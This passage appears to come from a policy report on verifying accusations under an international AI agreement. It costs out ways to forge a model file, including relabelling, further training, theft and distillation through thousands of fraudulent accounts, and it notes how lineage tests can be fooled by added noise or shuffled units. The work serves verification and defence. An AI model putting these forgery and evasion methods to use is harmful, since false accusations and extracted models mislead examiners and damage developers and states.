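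| Stolen model that the accused made lawfully | From almost nothing to the cost of an intelligence operation | Few chips, but inside access or skilled hackers | The theft | The coalition's records, or a commitment made before the theft | When the training took place, and whether it was permitted |

### Relabelling a public model

A freely downloaded AI model can now pass for the product of a secret project. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap is wider on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on those tasks in October 2026, six to seven months behind.

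The largest model in this group is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that it has 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on a set of coding, research and office work tests, though they still preferred Fable for their own work.

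These models also took a lot of compute to train. Moonshot reports training Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, then on roughly 15 trillion more to make Kimi K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, that is about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times the limit in the MIRI draft. A relabelled copy would fit the anonymous source's story quite well, including the number of active parameters. Renting eight H100s for a week to prepare and test the file would cost about $3,800.

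Examiners could quickly compare a file with every public model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A forger could pick an obscure model that fewer people would think to check, but obscure models tend to be small or weak, so they would be poor evidence of a huge secret run. Lineage tests recognise ordinary copies almost without error, so a copied model would survive a proper examination only if the forger had found a disguise that the tests miss.

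### Training a public model further

More training gives a forger's model abilities and habits that its parent lacks and that nobody has seen before. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor made from the same open Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, scored 63 on an index of coding ability. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's software and on its highest setting. Someone who knew Composer 2.5 only as a user could reasonably have taken it for an entirely new model.

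Lineage tests would still identify the parent model, as they did for the heavily retrained Llemma. If the source says that the accused trained the model from scratch, that result would disprove the claim.

An accuser could instead say openly that the file began as a public model and allege that the accused broke the MIRI draft's lower limit, which prohibits anyone from training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. That much compute costs about $196,000. A lineage match would then support the accusation instead of refuting it. If the parent model came from a company in the accused state, the match might look like confirmation, although anyone could have downloaded the same weights.

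This seems the most worrying of the cheap forgeries. The forger might not have to spend the $196,000, because no validated method measures how much compute went into further training. Examiners therefore couldn't show whether the further training exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and a careful panel would reject the file as proof. A less careful panel might be persuaded by a confirmed parent model, some striking new abilities and the accused state's lack of a good answer.

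### Training a model from scratch

If the forger pays for the whole training run, tests on the weights no longer help the accused. The model wasn't derived from an earlier one that investigators could identify, any sound estimate of its compute would support the accusation, and its training record would replay correctly. The forger has produced real evidence of large-scale training and falsely attributed it to the accused.

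A forger who carries out a real prohibited training run to produce the file has also committed the offence, provided that the agreement applies where the run took place. Examiners convinced that the run was real would have good reason to check whether anyone else, including the accuser and whoever supplied the file, had a thousand chips to spare. The forger would have to hide the cluster from the same chip monitoring that a genuine cheat would face, and rely on about twenty employees to stay silent. Those employees could also use the draft's anonymous reporting channels.

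A forger is about as likely to keep the run secret as a guilty state is. If a thousand chips can run unnoticed on a hospital's cooling equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn, they can do so in any country. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks. Such reports make it easier to believe that the accused carried out a secret run, but also that a third party could have assembled the chips.

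A forger could cut the chip bill from $5.3 million to $212,000 by training the model on 600 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The model would be weaker, but examiners have no reliable way to tell how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that recent open-weight models use about 400 tokens per parameter, twenty times the older rule of thumb. At that ratio, a model with 30 billion active parameters would be trained on 12 trillion tokens. Examiners who assumed that the disputed model was typical would therefore overestimate its training compute twentyfold. To catch the error, they would have to notice that it performed much worse than a model trained on that much data should, and the forger could narrow that gap by distillation.

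### Stealing a lawful model

In the last case, the accused did make the model, perhaps before the agreement took effect or under an exemption for medical research. A thief then takes the weights and presents them as the product of a prohibited run. The tokenizer, the training data, any watermark and any match with the accused's other models would all point to the right developer, but the date or the claim that the run was illegal would be false.

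The difficulty depends on who has access to the weights. The employee who leaked miqu worked for one of Mistral's customers and probably spent nothing. An intelligence service that had to break into a well-guarded laboratory might need years. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that developers have not fully implemented a framework for protecting weights from theft published by the research organisation RAND. Insiders are a risk even at large companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

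Good records are the defence against this forgery. If the coalition's technical body holds the final weights of a declared run, and not just their hash, it can recognise even an altered copy. But a model that predates the agreement might not be in these records. The accused could then clear itself only by producing a timestamped commitment from the time, and perhaps by admitting to a model it had kept secret for lawful military reasons. It might prefer to deny everything, and if the truth came out later, the denial would make it look guilty.

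### Copying behaviour without weights

A forger who starts from a public model or from nothing would probably want the result to behave like the accused's models. Distillation makes one model behave like another, and AI companies say that rivals have distilled their models on a very large scale. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

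The accusations became more specific in 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that in February Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a later letter to the Senate about another 28.8 million exchanges.

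By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July alone to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory that month. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". The ministry had already rejected an accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

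These allegations come from competitors who want stricter rules against the firms they accuse. But nobody disputes that distillation works. Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and DeepSeek published models it had distilled from R1. The figures are useful here mainly because they suggest how little copied text a developer considers worth having.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion in the running example. Training the 30-billion-parameter model on them once would cost about $11,000 and take 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any oversight. Buying the text would cost $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price of the fast version of Composer 2.5. Copying a developer's manner is thus much cheaper than training a capable model,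 but the forger needs a capable model to start with.

Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, details of the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, not on anyone's weights, and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The behaviour of a finished model is much less informative. OpenAI knows its own models better than any treaty examiner would, but after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

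In a treaty dispute, an accused company's server logs might be its best evidence that someone had imitated its model. If its chatbot had answered millions of oddly repetitive requests, the company could show those logs to examiners. But if the company publishes its weights, a forger can run the model privately and leave no logs. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, which makes Chinese developers easier to imitate unseen than American companies that keep their best models closed. Closed models are also becoming harder to copy. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

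Imitation may also reproduce a model's abilities unevenly. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in an independent British test of hacking skills, and was also weaker in mathematics. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. Moonshot may instead have put its effort elsewhere, so the gap is weak evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled. Still, it suggests that examiners should test a disputed file on subjects that a forger would have had little reason to copy.

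### Who could afford it

Almost any state could afford a forgery. Even $21 million is small compared with the leading developers' revenue. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $25 billion in the spring of 2026, or about $21 million every seven hours. A wealthy individual could pay for a $21 million run, and a small activist group or a criminal gang could afford the cheaper forgeries that start from a public model.

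The need for skill and secrecy limits who could forge a file by training a model from scratch. The forger needs people who have trained large models before, and most of them work for a few dozen companies, where colleagues would notice if a team disappeared for a year. States with their own AI industries could most easily assemble such a team, but under an agreement like the MIRI draft they would also have the most inspectors in their data centres. A state outside the agreement would have more freedom but would probably find it harder to get the chips and the people.

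The $21 million price applies only to a forger who has to start now. Developers train many models that they never release, because a better one comes along or the results disappoint. Each of these took real compute, and outside examiners have nothing to compare it with. A company or government that kept one from before the agreement could plant it years later at almost no cost, with no new training run for inspectors to detect. An old knowledge cutoff would make the file less convincing but would not prove it was planted, since developers can train new models on old text. The old model might also carry its maker's tokenizer or traces of its maker's data, which could lead examiners to the real source if they thought to look.

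### Before anyone examines the file

A forger who wants headlines, not a formal finding, might need very little evidence. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting data from its models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) pointed out that the company had offered no hard evidence for the link. A few minutes later, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the accusation in one sentence without that caveat. The press thus spread a serious charge against a named company on the accuser's word, though OpenAI may well be right, and the coverage doesn't show that the public believed the charge.

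A working model would make such a charge more vivid. Reporters could talk to it, and its answers might name a company in the accused state. Very few readers could tell whether the weights came from a secret cluster or a public website. Many would already find the story plausible, because governments and companies have spent two years accusing each other's developers of theft and smuggling. A relabelled model that cost $3,800 could convince these readers as well as one that cost $21 million.

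How long a cheap forgery adapted from an existing model would fool people depends mostly on whether the accuser released the file. Outsiders took only hours to link Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi, even without access to Composer 2's weights. If thousands of people could download the disputed file, somebody would probably run a lineage test and publish the parent model's name before the accused's five days for clarification ended. If the accuser showed the model only to selected journalists and allies, the accusation could remain credible for months.

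An honest accuser might have a good reason to keep the file private, since publishing it would give everyone a possibly dangerous and prohibited model. But the accuser could still give copies to several independent laboratories, including one that the accused trusts. If the accuser refuses to do that, a forgery made with little effort becomes more likely.

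## How much weight should examiners give a match?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis concluding that Huawei had built the model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Its main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the charge, and the public evidence has not settled the dispute. The value of such a match depends on how often it would occur if the accusation were false, and HonestAGI had measured that only roughly.

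### The Pangu correlation

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the group's method, which later benchmarks call PDF. It uses the attention blocks, the parts of each layer that relate a token to the tokens before it. Each block has four main weight matrices, known as query, key, value and output. The comparison works as follows:

1. For every layer, compute the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four matrices. This measures how widely the weights are spread.
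2. Put the results for one kind of matrix in order, from the first layer to the last, to form a curve.
3. Rescale each curve to the same average and spread, so that only its shape counts. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to fit.
4. Correlate the two models' curves for each kind of matrix and average the four results.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also tested the method on models known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen, and the curves stayed close together. They called an accidental match extremely unlikely, but they did not calculate its probability or decide in advance what score would count as a match.

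Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*). The lab acknowledged that some of its code came from other open-source projects and said it had kept their copyright notices (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This would explain another piece of HonestAGI's evidence, a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice doesn't show whether Huawei copied the weights, because a developer would have left it whether they borrowed only the code or the weights as well.

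The accusers were hard to identify. The paper lists six names and a group email address. zhangxinyue reports that the GitHub post's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives. A second anonymous post, by someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team, supported the accusation. A real team member could know where the starting weights came from, so this testimony might be stronger evidence than the correlation, but readers could not check who wrote it.

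### What a later test of the method found

An obvious weakness of PDF is that the spread of the weights often changes gradually with depth, and any two curves that rise together will correlate. For example, one invented six-layer model has spreads of 0.021, 0.022, 0.023, 0.024, 0.025 and 0.026, and another has spreads of 0.012, 0.013, 0.013, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.018. Their correlation is 0.94, although the curves share only an upward trend.

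In 2026 Chen and colleagues ran PDF on 27 pairs of models from different developers while testing their own method. They did not test Pangu, but their results show what scores unrelated models can get. Fifteen of the 27 pairs scored above 0.7, the top of HonestAGI's usual range, and five scored at least as high as Pangu and Qwen. The table compares some of their results with the disputed one:

| Pair | Relationship | PDF score |
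|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.999 |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B | Same company and series | 0.986 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | Same series, different sizes | 0.984 |
| Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Different developers | 0.956 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Different developers | 0.952 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | In dispute | 0.927 |
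| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B | Different developers | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B | Different developers | 0.482 |

Chen and colleagues tested 20 fine-tuned models, and each scored at least 0.997 with its base. Pangu's score is well below that, but this does not clear Huawei. Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and that much training could have lowered a score that began near 1. PDF also did very well on LeaFBench, a benchmark of ordinary derived models.

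A score of 0.927 could therefore come from either a retrained copy or an unrelated model. Five of the 27 unrelated pairs, about 19 per cent, scored at least that high, so even if every heavily retrained copy did too, such a score would be only about five times as common among copies as among unrelated models. That is reason to investigate further but far short of proof. The 19 per cent is a rough estimate, because the 27 pairs come from only eight models, all much smaller than Pangu.

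A better test would look for something that only inherited weights can explain, such as the internal orientation that MDIR compares. Zhang and Goldstein ran that comparison on Pangu, but they state no conclusion from it in their text. Huawei could also answer the accusation by opening a training record that starts from random weights. A Korean company opened its record the day after it faced a similar accusation.

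### A similarity of 0.99 between unrelated models

On 1 January 2026 the chief executive of Sionic AI, a Korean company, claimed on LinkedIn that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The charge was serious because Upstage was taking part in a national project that required models to be trained from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he pointed to a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the models' *LayerNorm* weights, which rescale the numbers entering each part of a layer. The next day Upstage held a public session in Seoul and disclosed the model's full training record. According to Digital Today, Upstage answered that the LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004 per cent of the model and that the similarity was a statistical illusion.

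Sionic AI then checked its first analysis, which had used *cosine similarity*, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises while the other falls. Subtracting each list's average from its entries first changes the similarity to −1.

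Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied this correction to the real models. The similarity between Solar and GLM, which had reached 0.99 in some layers, fell to about 0.01. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either, also scored 0.99 with both before the correction and about 0.02 after it. INTELLECT-3, which another company had fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1 before and after. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another, and withdrew its earlier argument.

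Comparisons with two other models would have prevented the mistake. The unrelated Phi would have shown that 0.99 was ordinary, and INTELLECT-3 would have shown what a real relationship looks like. Examiners of a disputed file need to compare it with both related and unrelated models, and the unrelated ones should be as much like the file as possible. If the file came from a mixture-of-experts model trained mostly on Chinese text, comparing it only with older American models would make any resemblance to a Chinese developer's work look more remarkable than it is.

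Kuditipudi and colleagues give an example in which the wrong comparison models produced a very small p-value. Two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained separately on nearly the same text. Their outputs had a similarity score of 0.798, higher than the 0.771 between one of them and its own fine-tuned version. Judged against an existing set of reference models, that score gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for independence, although the two models were independent. The p-value was so small because the reference models were less alike, since none of them shared so much training text.

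### Thresholds and abstention

Examiners should decide what score will count as a match before they see the result. Otherwise they can choose a threshold that gives the answer they want, or keep running tests until one gives a match. If 20 independent tests each have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one wrongly reports a match is about 18 per cent.

For some methods, the exact threshold hardly matters. Zhang and Goldstein set theirs from theory, without looking at known pairs, and found that any p-value threshold from 0.001 down to 10^-125105 gave the same answers on LeaFBench. Thakur and Khoury found scores of 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 for three descendants of Llama 2, while seven unrelated models of the same design scored below 0.00005. An examiner who chose a threshold of 0.5 by intuition would have missed the third descendant, which scored thousands of times higher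 than any unrelated model.

A threshold that works on clean files may fail on altered ones. Chen and colleagues scored Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B at 0.868 with their own method. After they added a small amount of random noise to the weights, the score fell to 0.426, which is within the range for unrelated models. The scores for fine-tuned models and their bases barely changed. Examiners should therefore test a threshold on noisy, rounded and further-trained files before relying on it.

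*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that can also return no decision. It combines four weight comparisons, one taken from HonestAGI's curves, to estimate the probability that two models are related. The tool reports a relationship at 0.90 or above, and suggestive but not conclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90. When it can't compute a comparison, it uses the average score of unrelated models instead, so that missing data never looks like a match. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these rules because they regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make.

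In a test on 13 public models whose developers had documented the parent model, the tool picked the right parent every time, with a lowest score of 0.94. In 107 comparisons between models from different families, the highest score was 0.66, so there were no false matches. This is a good result, but the false-match rate could still be as high as about 2.8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same few models appear in many of the comparisons.

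Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that the probabilities are less reliable than the rankings, because they fitted the probabilities to artificial models. A score of 0.94 does not mean that 94 of every 100 pairs with that score are related.

The tool's mistakes would matter in a treaty dispute. It reported "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model made by stacking layers of Mistral-7B, because it couldn't line up models with different numbers of layers. A lawyer could easily misread that result as evidence that SOLAR was trained independently. The tool also found the right parent for a lightly fine-tuned model but labelled the model a rounded copy. A dispute over the limit on further training would depend on whether the model had been copied or trained further.

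### Why a tiny p-value does not measure guilt

Suppose a lineage test links the disputed file to a public model from a company in the accused state, with a p-value below 10^-308. That result doesn't mean the accused's chance of being innocent is also below 10^-308.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are independent, so it is not the probability that they are independent. If examiners search a thousand models for the file's one true parent, using a test that never misses and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the test will report the true parent and, on average, about ten false ones. Each match has a p-value of 0.01 or less, but only about one in eleven is correct. A p-value of 10^-308 is small enough to remove this problem in practice, so examiners can be sure that the two models are related.

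Even with a match, examiners would not know who made the file, because Zhu and colleagues test whether two models were trained independently, not whether the accused is innocent. The match is equally likely whether the accused or a forger trained the public model further, so even a tiny p-value can't help examiners choose between them.

### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* measures how well evidence distinguishes between two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. Multiplying the earlier odds that the accusation is true by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

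Two examples with invented numbers show how much the ratio can vary. In both, the examiners start with odds of 1 to 4 that the accusation is true, a probability of 20 per cent.

In the first example, the file's tokenizer matches one that the accused has published. The examiners expect this in 90 per cent of true cases. They also expect it in 60 per cent of forgeries, because a competent forger would copy the tokenizer. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds that the accusation is true rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability rises only from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent.

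In the second example, the file shares weights with a checkpoint that the accused never released but had fixed by a commitment before the dispute. The examiners expect such a match in 95 per cent of true cases but only 1 per cent of forgeries, since most forgers could not get the checkpoint. The match is therefore 95 times as likely in a true case as in a forgery. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 95 gives odds of 23.75 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent.

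That 96 per cent depends on treating every false accusation as the work of a forger without access to the checkpoint. A thief could have taken the accused's lawful model and trained it further. Or the file might come from a run that the accused had declared, and the source might be lying or mistaken about its history. In both cases the weights would match about as often as if the accusation were true. If the examiners assign 10 of their original 80 percentage points of doubt to these possibilities, the calculation changes:

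| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the match | Before × chance | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accusation is true | 20% | 95% | 19.0% | 65% |
| A forger without the checkpoint made the file | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| The file comes from a stolen or lawfully declared model | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 33% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 29.2 per cent. The match nearly rules out an outside forger but leaves the ratio between the other two explanations unchanged at 2 to 1. Only other evidence can distinguish between them, such as the coalition's list of declared runs, signs of a break-in, or a dated training record.

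Examiners also should not multiply the two ratios to get 142.5. If the file descends from the accused's checkpoint, it will probably have the accused's tokenizer too, whether or not the accusation is true, so the tokenizer adds almost no further evidence once examiners know about the shared weights.

For a narrow question, such as whether one model descends from another, examiners can measure the ratio. Li and colleagues applied an existing test of model outputs to 160 pairs of a model and its original base, and to 2,400 pairs of unrelated models. The test correctly matched 146 of the related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. A match is therefore about 2,200 times as likely for related models as for unrelated ones, while a failure to match divides the odds of a relationship by about 11. The first figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false match, and it could well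 be a few hundred.

Nobody can measure how often a forger would copy a tokenizer or steal a checkpoint, because there is no collection of known treaty forgeries to count. Examiners have to estimate these rates by judgement, and they should publish their estimates and reasons. They should also show how much the final probability depends on the starting odds. From odds of 1 to 99, the 95-to-1 match in the second illustration would raise the probability only to about 49 per cent. Starting odds depend on intelligence reports and on how far one government distrusts another, so a technical panel would do better to report the likelihood ratio and let each government apply its own starting odds.

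### Custody of the file

No agreement yet has a procedure for examining a disputed model. A sound procedure would begin with a record of everyone who handles the file. The examiners would make a working copy, seal the original storage device and log who receives each copy. The accuser would give a signed account of how it obtained the file, and could name its source to the examiners alone if wider disclosure would put the source in danger. The examiners should check that account as they would any other claim.

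Examiners should also log every conversion they make. Many tests need the weights in a particular format. If the accused later disputes the result, another laboratory must be able to reproduce the converted file from the original.

Reference models need the same care, because someone who wants a false match can tamper with them too. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider an attack in which a dishonest claimant presents a forged parent model and forged evidence. Their defence assumes that a platform holds the parent's original records where the claimant can't change them. In a treaty dispute, examiners should likewise take reference models from archives that predate the accusation, and refuse any that the accuser supplies.

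Before testing begins, the panel should write down the tests, software versions, comparison models, thresholds and criteria for an inconclusive result, and publish a hash of the plan. It can add tests later if the results raise new questions, but its report should mark them as additions.

### Decoys and several laboratories

People who know which file belongs to the accused may read an ambiguous result the way they expect. To prevent this, a coordinator who does no testing should give each laboratory a set of files with neutral names. One is the disputed file and the rest are *decoys*, whose origins only the coordinator knows.

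A useful test set would include real descendants of the accused's public models and unrelated models with the same tokenizer or similar training text. It should also include forgeries made by a separate team, which most benchmarks lack. Laboratories would recognise famous public models used as decoys, so the coordinator would have to train some of them further or rearrange their weights.

The number of decoys limits how low a false-match rate the panel can claim. If a laboratory makes no false match among 30 unrelated decoys, its true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 decoys with no false match. The coordinator could use existing pairs of unrelated models for most of these and keep the expensive custom forgeries for the blind test.

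At least three laboratories should do the work, with one chosen by the accuser, one by the accused and one by both. Each should write its own software if it can, and deposit its results with the coordinator before seeing the others'. Different results would expose a programming error or a corrupted copy. Agreement is less informative, because laboratories that use the same flawed method will make the same mistake. For example, they could all have correctly computed Sionic AI's first similarity score as 0.99 without discovering the error that a comparison with an unrelated model exposed.

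In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends similar rules for testing whether states could evade an AI agreement. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funds the tests, and have others repeat them. For sensitive work, he suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

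### Comparing the file with secret models

The strongest match in the illustrations involved a checkpoint that the accused had never released. To look for such a match, examiners have to compare the disputed file with models that the accused wants to keep secret for commercial or military reasons. Daley argues that monitoring should be *filterable*, meaning that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning its secrets, and the state can check what the inspectors collected and kept. He adds that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

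One option is to compare the files in a sealed room at the accused's site. Both sides inspect the software, then bring their files to a computer with no outside connection. The computer compares the files and reports only "match", "no match" or "inconclusive". Both sides then watch the staff destroy the storage devices. MDIR would suit this arrangement because it can start with a single pair of matrices, so the accused might not have to bring the rest of its weights. If that first comparison found nothing, the accused's model could still be a disguised copy, and the examiners would need more of the accused's weights to rule that out.

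A smaller disclosure might sometimes be enough. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool works from samples of about half a million weights for each kind of matrix. In one check, a heavily rounded copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. An accused state could reveal a similar sample of a secret model and keep nearly all of the model hidden. If the state had committed to the model in small blocks, it could also prove that the sample came from that model.

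The positions of the sampled weights must be unpredictable. The published tool uses a fixed public rule to choose them, so a forger who got hold of a sample could copy those values into another file. Examiners should draw the positions at random after they have recorded the hash of the disputed file and the accused has made its commitment. Comparing sampled weights would miss a copy whose maker had shuffled the hidden units, so a failed match would be only weak evidence that the file is not a copy.

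Even with one-word results, an accuser that could submit unlimited files could find out whether the accused had built its secret model on a particular American or Chinese one. The rules should therefore allow comparisons only with the disputed file, and only for models on an agreed list. Daley also proposes that a technical body test in advance what inspectors could learn from repeated questions, or by combining the answers with other information. A zero-knowledge proof could limit what the comparison reveals, but it could not stop the accused from leaving an incriminating model off the list. "No match" would therefore cover only the models that the accused had submitted.

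The acceptable level of doubt is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. No technical measurement could have settled which number was right, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Parties to an AI agreement will likewise have to choose how strong a match must be to justify an inspection, a sanction or an attack. They should set these thresholds before any file appears, because afterwards each government will know which threshold suits it.
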